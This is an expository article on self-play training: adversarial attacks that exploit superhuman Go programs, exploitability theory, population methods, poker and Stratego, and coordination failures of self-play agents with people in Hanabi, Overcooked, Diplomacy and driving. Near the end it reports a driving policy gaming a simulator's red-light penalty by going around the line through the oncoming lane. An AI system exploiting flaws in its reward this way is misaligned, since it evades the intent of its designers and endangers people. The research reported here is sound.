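Tseng and colleagues compare the programs with people in one of their tests of robustness. A program fails if someone with ordinary skill, stepping in at a moment chosen by an observer who knows where the program is about to go wrong, could reliably turn its loss into a win. All of the defended programs failed. In the cyclic attacks, an amateur could nearly always save the game by capturing the group inside the ring before it was too late. In the gift attack, the amateur would only have to keep the two stones. A human expert also carried out several of the new attacks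 by hand.

Extra search did not make up for this. The defended programs needed more search to beat the strongest attackers than to beat copies of themselves that used 512 visits, even though those copies play Go far better than the attackers.

Tseng and colleagues suggest finding ways to generate varied attacks with less compute, and training methods that let a program learn more from each attack. A program could also keep learning while in use, so that an opponent couldn't practise against a fixed target. Developers could also replace ordinary self-play with training against a population of different strategies, in the hope that one of them would build rings long before an outsider did.

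## When self-play guarantees an unbeatable strategy

In 1951, mathematicians proved that a form of self-play, in which a player trains against many different strategies, leads to a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Wang and colleagues note that this result encouraged the view that self-play programs should be hard to exploit. KataGo's training did not meet the proof's conditions, but researchers have since built several methods that come closer to meeting them.

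### The worst case as a number

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. A table of payoffs can describe any such game. Each row is a complete plan for one player, each column is a complete plan for the other, and the entry a<sub>ij</sub> is what the row player gains when plan i meets plan j. Players can also randomise. If the row player chooses plans with probabilities p and the column player with probabilities q, the row player's average gain is

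payoff(p, q) = Σ p<sub>i</sub> a<sub>ij</sub> q<sub>j</sub>

where the sum runs over every pair of plans.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game has a minimax value, v. The row player has a strategy that gains at least v on average against anyone, and the column player has one that never concedes more than v. A pair of strategies like this is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. This value turns exploitability into a formula. For the row player's strategy p, it is

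exploitability(p) = v − (the lowest payoff(p, q) over all q)

Rock-paper-scissors has a value of 0 if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. A player who always chooses rock loses 1 per round to an opponent who always chooses paper, so that strategy has an exploitability of 1. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses ½ − ¼ = ¼ per round to the same opponent. Choosing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

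An unexploitable strategy doesn't necessarily win by much. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each action a third of the time only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. The strategy guarantees that the player won't lose on average, even if the opponent knows it. In Go, where both players see the whole board, a perfect player wouldn't need to randomise because a single fixed plan can achieve the value of the game, though nobody can calculate that plan for a full-size board.

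### Learning from the average of the past

Suppose a program starts with rock, and each new version learns the best response to the version before it. The versions will cycle through rock, paper, and scissors forever. Each new version beats its predecessor every time, but every version has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible.

George Brown proposed a different rule, now known as fictitious play. In every round, each player chooses the action that would do best against the average of the opponent's past actions. Starting from rock, both players choose rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. The runs get longer because the average of a longer history takes more rounds to change. The table uses formulas for this sequence from *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Yuanhao Wang, 2025).

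| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% | 0.222 |
| 900 | 31.1% | 33.3% | 35.6% | 0.022 |
| 90,000 | 33.1% | 33.3% | 33.6% | 0.002 |

A hundred times as many rounds of self-play makes the average strategy ten times less exploitable. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that average play approaches equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many plans.

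The simple cycle of best responses also averages a third each, but this matches the equilibrium only because rock-paper-scissors is symmetrical. If a win with rock were worth 2 points instead of 1, the equilibrium would be a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors. The cycling versions would still average a third each, and an opponent who always played rock would gain a third of a point per round against that average. Fictitious play would approach the equilibrium proportions.

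The guarantee requires a game between two players with exactly opposed interests. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), Lloyd Shapley found a variant of rock-paper-scissors in 1964 that was not zero-sum and in which fictitious play never converges. Each response must also be the best one available against the average of all past play. Even then, the guarantee applies only to the average strategy. In round 90,000, each player still picks a single action, and an opponent who knew which one could beat it. A developer therefore has to keep the old policies and choose among them at random, or train one network to reproduce their average.

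The last condition is enough rounds, which can mean a very large number. Under the general bound that follows from Robinson's proof, the two players' combined exploitability shrinks at least as fast as t<sup>−1/(m+n−2)</sup>, where t is the number of rounds and m and n are the numbers of plans. Even tic-tac-toe has more than 10<sup>567</sup> plans that behave differently, according to *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020). With so many plans, the bound guarantees almost no reduction in exploitability over any practical number of rounds.

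Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate was always about t<sup>−1/2</sup>, as in rock-paper-scissors. Yuanhao Wang disproved this with a game of ten actions per player in which the rate is only t<sup>−1/3</sup>. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono then proved in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) that the rate can be arbitrarily slow. One of their games has 76 actions per player and a rate of t<sup>−1/8</sup>, so cutting the exploitability by a factor of ten takes a hundred million times as many rounds. They built these games to be slow. Ordinary games may converge much faster, but nobody has a general way to tell which ones will.

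AlphaZero's self-play differs from fictitious play in most of these respects. The current network plays both sides, so it learns to respond to its latest version rather than to the average of all its versions. Each update improves the policy slightly but stops far short of a best response. In matches, the program uses the newest network. Whether these differences cause trouble depends on the game.

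### Games in which strength runs in circles

A game is transitive if each player has a rating and the difference between two players' ratings decides how they do against each other. It is cyclic if every player's wins against some opponents are balanced by losses to others, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proved that every symmetric zero-sum game between trained agents is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

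Suppose self-play produces versions A, B and C, with ratings of 0, 1 and 2. The cyclic part of the game adds c to B's margin over A, to C's margin over B, and to A's margin over C. Then B beats A by 1 + c, C beats B by 1 + c, and C's margin over A is 2 − c. If c is 0.5, C beats A by 1.5, so each version beats every earlier one. If c is 3, each version beats the one before it by 4, but C loses to A by 1. A program that plays only against its latest version appears to improve steadily in both cases.

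Self-play works very well when the transitive part dominates. A program also learns more from an opponent of equal strength than from a much weaker one, which it would beat however it played. But testing more agents can't prove that a game is transitive. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that seems worse than all the others may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed yet.

Czarnecki and colleagues argue that the cyclic part shrinks as players improve. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height represents strength and width represents how many strategies at that level beat each other in cycles. Beginners who try to lose are at the narrow bottom. The wide middle contains many styles of play that counter one another. Near the top, few styles remain, and the stronger player usually wins.

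"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that strategies of middling skill can form enormous cycles, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In Go, two players could begin by filling their own halves of the board in an order that encodes an identity number of about 1,000 bits. Each could then read the other's number, look up who is supposed to win, and play or resign accordingly. Any pattern of wins and losses is possible among such strategies, including a cycle of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies. Nobody would play Go like this, but the construction shows that the rules allow cycles of this length.

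The narrowing toward the top is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it comes from small games. Czarnecki and colleagues created about a thousand players per board game by giving search programs different depths and random seeds, then measured how they did against each other. They tested Go only on 3-by-3 and 4-by-4 boards. They also used results from 900 agents that DeepMind had trained for the video game StarCraft II, but warned that the shape partly reflected how those agents were trained. All nine of their tests of real games showed the spinning-top shape. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of Chinese chess, found a similar shape in over 10,000 online games between people. It also found a cycle among successive versions of an AlphaZero-style program.

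If the hypothesis held for trained Go programs, those far above human level should have few such cycles left. Wang and colleagues' results count against this, because their attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. In the terms of the example above, the cyclic part outweighed the gap in ordinary skill between a beginner and a superhuman player. The board game tests were unlikely to reveal this, because none of the players in them had trained to beat a particular opponent.

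A weaker version of the hypothesis could still be true. A perfect player never loses on average, so the top must be narrow somewhere, and KataGo may be further from that narrow part than its results against people suggested. Czarnecki and colleagues had also warned that training algorithms can find weak strategies that happen to beat the current opponents, and that cycles may therefore be a bigger problem for programs than for people.

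### Training against a population

If a program keeps cycling through the same strategies, it can train against many opponents at once. Czarnecki and colleagues grouped strategies into clusters by strength, so that the best mixture of one cluster at least ties with any weaker cluster. They proved that if the training population contains a whole cluster, any new policy that beats every member must belong to a stronger cluster. In their simulations, small populations cycled, while populations above a critical size nearly always reached the strongest strategies. But a designer can't work out the critical size without searching the entire game.

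Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) builds the population one policy at a time. The "oracle" is a training run that produces a good response to a given opponent. At each step, PSRO plays all the policies in the population against each other, calculates the equilibrium mixture for the table of results, trains a new policy against that mixture, and adds the new policy to the population. In rock-paper-scissors, a population containing only rock leads to paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to always play paper, so the next policy is scissors. With all three in the population, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. The process then stops because no policy can beat that mixture on average.

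In a finite game with exact best responses, PSRO always stops at an equilibrium, though in the worst case it has to add every strategy first. In practice, reinforcement learning produces each response and may miss the best one. Stopping then no longer guarantees an equilibrium, because a training run that finds no winning response doesn't prove that none exists.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared such methods on two games with many cycles. In one, Colonel Blotto, two players each divide ten coins among three areas, and whoever puts more coins in an area wins it. Self-play did worst when the team scored only its final agent. When the team kept all the agents it produced, self-play slightly outperformed two of the three population methods in Blotto but still came last in the other game. The best method in both games trained each useful agent against opponents it could already beat or tie, which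 preserved a variety of strengths. The team scored each population by how well its best mixture of agents did against the other populations. This compares the methods fairly, but it doesn't measure how a new opponent would do against any of them.

DeepMind's AlphaStar applied the idea to StarCraft II, in which players build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. Its league contained main agents, which were meant to become strong against every opponent, and two kinds of exploiter. Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters looked for them in the league as a whole. The main agents then trained against the strategies the exploiters had found. In 2019, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the highest league open to human players.

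During training, the exploiters partly tested how exploitable the main agents were, but the main agents also learned from playing them. The defended Go programs had also trained against attackers, and they beat those attackers but lost to new ones. Nobody appears to have published an independent attack on the finished AlphaStar comparable to the one on KataGo, so its remaining exploitability is unknown.

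Some direct evidence suggests that training against a population of opponents makes policies harder to exploit. In 2022, Czempin and Gleave trained policies this way in two simple environments, then trained new attackers against them. The attackers took longer to succeed than they did against ordinary policies, and larger populations gave more protection. Tseng and colleagues consider population methods promising for Go partly because of such results.

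### Regret minimisation in poker

Researchers have come closer to a guaranteed result in poker than in any other game that people play seriously. Their main method is counterfactual regret minimisation. A player's regret for an action is how much better it would have done, in total over all rounds so far, if it had always chosen that action instead of following its policy. In the next round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to that action's positive regret.

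Suppose a player chooses scissors in the first round of rock-paper-scissors and loses to rock. Paper would have scored 1 instead of −1, so its regret is 2. Rock would have tied, so its regret is 1. So in the next round, the player chooses paper with probability ⅔ and rock with probability ⅓. If two players' average regrets per round both fall below some number ε, their average strategies have a combined exploitability of at most 2ε. Training therefore provides a bound on how exploitable the strategies are, which a win rate can't provide.

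A poker player makes decisions at many points in a hand, and the method keeps regrets for each one. It weights each regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to that point. The regrets are called "counterfactual" because this weight leaves out the player's own probability of going there. Leaving it out matters for coverage because a decision still gets full updates when the player's current policy avoids it, unlike in AlphaZero's self-play. The basic form of the poker method also goes through every decision in the game on each pass.

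In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta used a faster version of the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes and about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> decision points. They computed the best response to the finished strategy and found that it would win only about a thousandth of a big blind (a forced bet that sets the stakes) per hand on average, too little for a person to detect reliably in a lifetime of play.

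No-limit hold'em is far larger than limit hold'em because players choose their own bet sizes. For years, the leading programs solved a simplified version that lumped similar hands and bets together. In 2017, Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling tested several of these programs with a search for good responses that takes little compute and gives a lower bound on exploitability. Some programs lost more per hand than they would have by folding every time. They had nearly solved their simplified games, but opponents in the full game could make bets that those games left out.

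Two later programs, DeepStack and Libratus, calculated new solutions during play, and both beat professionals. The same low-compute search found no way to beat DeepStack, which is encouraging, but a stronger search might still succeed. Wang and colleagues note that the search relies on rules of thumb about poker, so it can't check Go programs in the same way.

### Stratego

The methods that worked for poker need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. According to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), a hold'em player can have 1,326 possible hands, while a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10<sup>33</sup> ways.

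DeepMind's DeepNash learned Stratego by playing itself, without a league or search. Ordinary learning tends to circle around an equilibrium, as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepNash's training added a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which damped the circling until the policy settled. That policy then became the new reference, and the process repeated. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that DeepNash won nearly every match against existing Stratego programs and ranked third among the human experts on the Gravon games platform.

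Google DeepMind (2022) wrote that DeepNash's style of play converges to a Nash equilibrium and is therefore very hard to exploit, and credited this for its all-time top-three ranking. The ranking is weak evidence that DeepNash is hard to exploit, because it measures results against people who mostly played normal Stratego. KataGo had even better results against people and was still exploitable. The theory supports convergence under ideal conditions, which a neural network trained on a sample of games only approximates.

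Sokota and colleagues' program Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself, about a thirtieth as many as DeepNash, at roughly a five-hundredth of the computing cost. Ataraxos also damped its learning, strongly at first and more gently later. When the team relaxed the damping too quickly, the policy improved fast, but then lost most of its randomness and often became easy to exploit.

In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, and won 15, drew four and lost one. The match was partly a test of exploitability. The team told Niemeijer that the program would not adapt, paid him for each win and draw, and gave him time to prepare between games. At that year's world championship, visitors lost 38 of 40 games to it.

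This is much better evidence than a ranking, though Niemeijer had only 20 games in which to find a weakness, while the cyclic attacker played a million against KataGo. Ataraxos also relies on self-play in ways that an unusual opponent might exploit. Before each move, it guesses the hidden pieces with a network trained on its own games, then plays out possible continuations using its own policy for both sides. The team randomly switched off parts of the guessing network during training to help it handle opponents who play very differently. Nobody appears to have trained an attacker against Ataraxos to test whether this is enough.

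Other recent work suggests that a program may not need a population to become strong. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for an online war game entirely against its current version. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games and beat the strongest human player 189–67. In matches, they used a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand updates. They suggest that the average retains skills against opponents that the newest version no longer meets. This resembles fictitious play, but Robinson's proof doesn't cover it, because averaging networks' parameters is not the same as averaging their strategies.

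Straka and colleagues also describe a study by Rudolph and colleagues that measured exploitability in standard benchmark games. Carefully tuned simple reinforcement learning matched or beat PSRO, fictitious play and regret minimisation. Methods that depart from the conditions of the proofs are therefore not always more exploitable, at least in games small enough for researchers to check.

### Weaknesses that appear after training

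OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, controlled all five characters on its side, so a match against a human team was effectively a two-player game. It trained against both its current version and a changing selection of older ones. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, and soon afterwards OpenAI ran an unusually large public test, letting anyone play against it online for a few days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games and lost the other 42 to 29 teams, a few of which beat it repeatedly.

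An average win rate of 99.4% would suggest that any team had less than a 1% chance of winning, but some teams won repeatedly, which suggests that they had found something that worked. Some may just have been very good, but Czarnecki and colleagues also mention exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five. Thousands of teams tried different approaches, so the event reached situations that self-play and a few exhibition matches had not.

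Researchers have begun to automate this kind of search. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes a method called MADRID and uses it to test TiZero, a strong program for simulated football. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 areas and, for each one, keeps the most damaging starting position it has found with the ball in that area. It repeatedly alters a stored position, lets TiZero play on from there, and compares the result with another policy's result from the same position. If the other policy does much better, TiZero has made an avoidable mistake, and MADRID stores the position. Some of the mistakes it found involved the offside rule.

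MADRID maps many weaknesses, while an attacker trained to win usually ends up exploiting only one. The positions it finds could also serve as starting points for more training. But MADRID can place the players and the ball anywhere, so it can find weaknesses that no opponent could bring about in a real match. It can also miss mistakes that all its comparison policies share. An attacker in Go has to reach the damaging position through legal moves against a program that is playing to win, so a successful attack is stronger evidence of a weakness that opponents can exploit, but a failed attack is weaker evidence that there is none.

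### How much of this applies to Go

Go meets the theory's conditions on the game, since it has two players, opposed interests and exact rules. The proofs for fictitious play and regret minimisation also assume that the learner can find a best response or visit every decision, but the game on a full-size board is too large for either. No theorem establishes how exploitable a Go program will be after any feasible amount of training.

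The nine rounds of attack and defence were closer to fictitious play than ordinary self-play is. Tseng and colleagues note that each defender's training data included games from all the earlier rounds, so the defender learned from a rough average of past attackers, which is probably why it kept beating them. But fictitious play's guarantee applies in the limit of infinitely many responses, and this process had only nine approximate ones.

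Tseng and colleagues name PSRO and DeepNash's method as candidates for Go, but nobody appears to have trained a full-size program with either and then attacked it. The total compute would depend mainly on how much each attacker needs. If a hundred attackers each needed as much as the original one, they would take about 222,000 GPU-days, around 14 times as much as KataGo's own training. If each could build on earlier attackers, as the one against the May 2024 network did for 293 GPU-days, the total would be closer to 29,000. It isn't known whether a hundred would be enough.

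Even a program that beat all of these attackers would lack the kind of guarantee available for limit hold'em, where researchers could compute the best response to a strategy instead of training another attacker.

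## Self-play agents among people

The guarantees for self-play do not hold when players can gain together. A mistake, or even a difference in habits, can then hurt both players, and a program that has only played with copies of itself has no practice with players whose habits differ from its own.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, illustrate this with two small games. In the competitive one, the program chooses a branch that earns it 3 points against the best reply, and a bad reply raises this to 7. In the cooperative one, where both players get the same score, the program chooses a branch that earns 8 points if its partner replies well but only 1 if the partner replies badly.

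### Two conventions that don't mix

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road without markings. They pass safely and score 1 if both keep left or both keep right. Otherwise they score 0.

| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Keep right** | 0 | 1 |

If a policy keeps left with probability x and meets a copy of itself, keeping left scores x on average and keeping right scores 1 − x. A policy that starts at x = 0.51 therefore learns to keep left more often, which makes keeping left even more rewarding, until x reaches 1. A policy that starts at 0.49 ends at 0. If one company's training run ends with left and another's ends with right, each policy scores a perfect 1 with its own copies but 0 with the other company's policy.

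Driving on the left and driving on the right are both Nash equilibria. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players can learn different equilibria without harm, because each player's equilibrium strategy guarantees the value of the game by itself. Drivers need to have learned the same equilibrium. More self-play can't fix a mismatch, because encounters with drivers who keep to the other side disappear from the training distribution as the convention takes hold.

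*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which self-play never finds the best choice for strangers. Two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Matching on any of nine levers scores 1 point, and matching on the tenth scores 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but two strangers who each pick one of the nine match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They would do much better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both single out.

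Their training method, other-play, leads agents to this choice. It keeps the rules the same but randomly relabels the game for each partner. An agent that always pulls the third lever will then usually pull a different lever from its partner, so it learns to prefer the lever that can still be identified after relabelling.

### Private signals in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team builds five stacks, one per colour, by playing cards in numerical order, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use a hint to tell a partner which of the partner's cards have a certain colour or number. The game ends if the team makes three wrong plays. Because hints are limited, good teams develop conventions that give a hint more than its literal meaning.

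For each training method, the team trained 12 agents with various network designs and random starting values, then paired each agent with itself and with the other 11. The team also trained some agents to predict whether each card in their hand was playable, safe to discard, or unknown.

| Training method | Average score with itself | Average score with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
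| Self-play with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play with the extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores in the middle column are almost identical, so a developer who tested agents only with their own copies would see no reason to prefer any method. In one pair of self-play agents, a hint of a certain colour meant "discard your first card" to the agent that gave it and "play your second card" to its partner. Other-play prevents this by shuffling the colours, but the designers must know in advance which relabellings leave the game unchanged. Shuffling also leaves some private conventions in place, such as one agent's use of a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

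Hu and colleagues also trained a population of agents together, which is one of the remedies for cycling in competitive games. In Hanabi, the resulting agents did not cooperate well with partners they had not trained with.

Twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% of games with the self-play agent. When games with the same deck are compared, the other-play agent did better on 15 decks, worse on three and equally well on two.

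The self-play agent in this test had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting values. Its poor results with people suggest that separate training runs can develop the same convention, perhaps because they share a network design and learning method, even when people can't follow it.

### Two cooks in one kitchen

Carroll and colleagues tested cooperation in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it on a dish, which earns the team 20 points. In some of the five kitchens the cooks easily get in each other's way, and in one, neither cook can make and serve a soup alone.

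Some agents learned through ordinary self-play and others by training in a population. A third group learned to cooperate with a simple model of a human player. The team trained this model to copy people's moves, using half of the 12 to 17 recorded games between people for each kitchen. It used the other half to train a second model, which stood in for people in the tests.

The agents trained by self-play or in a population did very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the stand-in. The stand-in's weak play accounts for only part of this gap, because an agent trained with the stand-in scored much higher with it.

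In the main test, 60 people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agents trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than either alternative. They did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. The advantage was smaller than it had been with the stand-in. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because real people learned to work around the agents' habits.

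Some of those habits were very rigid. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one. They waited for the human to serve soup from it while the human was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents trained without human data usually relied on traffic flowing in one direction for a given task, and kept bumping into the human until the human gave way.

The human model also behaved more randomly than a self-play partner, so the agents trained with it may have benefited from variety as well as from human habits. Carroll and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result, partly because population training did not help. But they acknowledge that self-play over a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

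Later work gives some support to training with varied partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested an agent called CoMeDi, whose training partners followed deliberately different conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, 25 people played with four kinds of agent. CoMeDi was the only one to score significantly above 3.25, the average for people paired with an expert human.

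A varied set of self-play partners can still leave out things that people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. An agent trained with a varied pool of self-play partners ignored this preference and added onions, which made worthless mixed soups. Its training partners played in different ways, but they had all learned only to score points. A designer would have to add partners with other preferences, even ones that lower the score.

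### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, and the first to control 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. Everyone chooses orders for their units at the same time. A unit can support another unit's move, so players often benefit from helping each other. The total score is fixed, but two players can both gain at the expense of the other five, so the guarantee for two-player games does not apply. Researchers often study "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players can't exchange messages.

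Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program, DORA, entirely by self-play in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021). They started with a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, which has the same map and nearly the same rules as the seven-player game. DORA became superhuman at this version. They then trained it on the seven-player game and tested it with agents whose training had started from human games.

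One of those human-data agents did extremely badly when it played with six copies of DORA, and one DORA underperformed when it played with six of those agents. If DORA had just been weak, the lone human-data agent should have done well. The results fit two groups with incompatible conventions, each of which puts an outsider at a disadvantage. Although DORA's opponents were programs, their play came from human games. DORA succeeded with two players, so the huge number of possible orders alone can't explain its failure with seven.

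The gap would be even wider if agents also exchanged messages. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) points out that agents that invented their own language through self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English. The paper introduces Diplodocus, an agent for the no-press game that combines self-play with a penalty for departing from a policy learned from human games. Diplodocus plays well with people, unlike agents trained from scratch.

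The two-driver game helps explain why such a penalty can work. When x is near 0.5, keeping left and keeping right score almost the same, so even a weak pull toward the side people use can determine which convention develops. Self-play then reinforces the human convention instead of one that only the agents share.

### Self-play on simulated roads

Driving provides the strongest evidence that self-play can prepare an agent to act among others it has not trained with. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy at Apple without recordings of human driving. Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. The policy drove 1.6 billion km, about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

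One network controlled every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, but the team made these road users behave differently by randomising many features:

- **Driving style:** The reward combined progress toward a destination with penalties for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and uncomfortable driving. The weights varied, so some drivers were cautious, others often ran red lights, and a few drove against the traffic.
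- **Vehicles:** Road users were between 0.8 and 7 metres long and differed in how they steered and accelerated.
- **Roads and signals:** The team stretched, skewed and mirrored eight maps to make 128. It also varied the timing of traffic lights, removed some of them, and left others permanently green.
- **Erratic drivers:** Up to 5% of drivers occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason.

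Each driver could see the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, but not their destinations or driving styles. Copies of the policy often behaved differently from one another, so the policy couldn't rely on one convention as easily as a Hanabi agent can.

Most of the simulated driving was routine, such as following a straight road, and taught the network little. The team therefore discarded about 80% of the data and kept the moments when an action turned out noticeably better or worse than the network had predicted. This more than doubled training speed and produced a more reliable policy.

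Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three outside benchmarks without further training. The CARLA scores in the table are averages over three sets of routes.

| Benchmark | Self-play policy | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 |

The earlier systems had been trained or designed specifically for each benchmark. Waymax has no official overall score, so the team created one from progress, collisions and driving off the road. The policy collided in 187 of 44,097 Waymax scenarios. By the team's own analysis, only five of those collisions were both avoidable and the policy's fault.

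This is impressive evidence that the policy can handle traffic unlike its own copies, but the other drivers in these tests were not people. nuPlan and Waymax start scenes from recordings of real roads, then use simple rules to control the other cars' speeds. CARLA also uses rule-based traffic, with added events such as a pedestrian running into the road. These simulated drivers don't negotiate, take offence or change their habits in response to the policy.

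The policy drove over 3 million km, or 17.5 years, between incidents in a test where every other road user was a copy of it, set to drive cautiously. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also removed the random variations in vehicle handling and used ordinary traffic lights. They compare the result with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers, and 24,800 km per crash in one study of San Francisco. Like a Hanabi agent's score when it plays with itself, the result shows that the policy is very consistent, but not how often it would crash among people.

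### Why driving may be easier than Diplomacy

Much of what drivers need to agree on is already in the map and the reward. Gigaflow rewards a car for following the direction of its lane, so the cars don't have to settle on a side of the road through self-play. The training therefore uses human knowledge, though no human driving data. A driver can also respond to most surprises by slowing down, and most encounters last only seconds. A Diplomacy player has no equally safe response to an unreliable ally, and one misunderstanding can affect the rest of the game.

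Self-play agents can still fail to follow conventions that are missing from the reward, as Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) found in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained smaller policies with a similar method on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the policies in real traffic. In each of 63 test encounters, one copy of a policy approached a junction on the main road while another approached from a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of encounters the car on the main road gave way instead. Hiding the lines changed which car gave way in only one encounter.

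The copies learned to cross safely while largely ignoring the give-way rule. A person on the main road would normally expect the other car to wait, so this behaviour could be dangerous in traffic that includes human drivers. Sisask and colleagues did not include a reward for giving way, partly because it is hard to define when a car has done so.

Human data offers a way to teach such conventions without defining each one. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, used a very simple reward: +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They first trained a network to copy a small sample of human driving. They then trained a new policy by self-play to reduce

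loss = self-play loss + λ × (average difference from the human-like network)

where λ sets the strength of the human influence. The average covers situations that the policy meets in self-play, so the human influence reaches situations that are not in the recordings. The human-like network has to extrapolate there, and its guidance may be poor.

The policies drove for the equivalent of about 63 years in self-play. In the test, each policy controlled one car while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. The last row is for SMART, a leading imitation system.

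| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with human data | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with human data | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with human data | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with human data | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. In one example, the policy waited for other cars where the policy trained by self-play alone squeezed through a narrow gap. But it also left the road more often, and the share of scenarios it completed without a collision or leaving the road barely changed, at 96.8% compared with 96.7% for self-play alone. The recorded drivers couldn't respond to the policy, so the test covers only one side of how two people negotiate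 at a junction.

Researchers disagree about how closely to tie a policy to human behaviour. *SPACeR* (2025) calls divergence from human driving one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and guides training with a large model of human drivers. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that imitation can confine a policy to what the recordings contain, whereas self-play is partly meant to explore beyond them. Both concerns are reasonable, because there is good reason for a policy to copy people's conventions about who goes first, but much less reason for it to copy their reactions in an emergency.

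### What the simulator leaves out

A self-play policy can train only on what its simulator represents. In Gigaflow, pedestrians move by the same equations as cars, with smaller dimensions and different settings, so a policy trained there will not learn how people on foot stop, turn or step sideways. *SHRED* (2026) therefore trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together but gives each its own way of moving, rewards and kinds of destination.

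Gigaflow also supplies the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, with some noise, whereas a real car must infer them from cameras and other sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) narrows this gap with a simulator that produces images from the driver's viewpoint, so the policy learns to drive from pixels. The images still contain only the objects and conditions the simulator can draw.

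Simulators also contain errors, and a policy may learn to exploit them. Sisask and colleagues' simulator penalised a car for crossing a line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy learned to go around it through the oncoming lane. When the team reviewed 110 red-light violations on the CARLA benchmark, about 16% were of this kind. The rest occurred because CARLA, unlike the training simulator, also penalised cars that had crossed the line before the light turned red but had not yet fully entered the junction.

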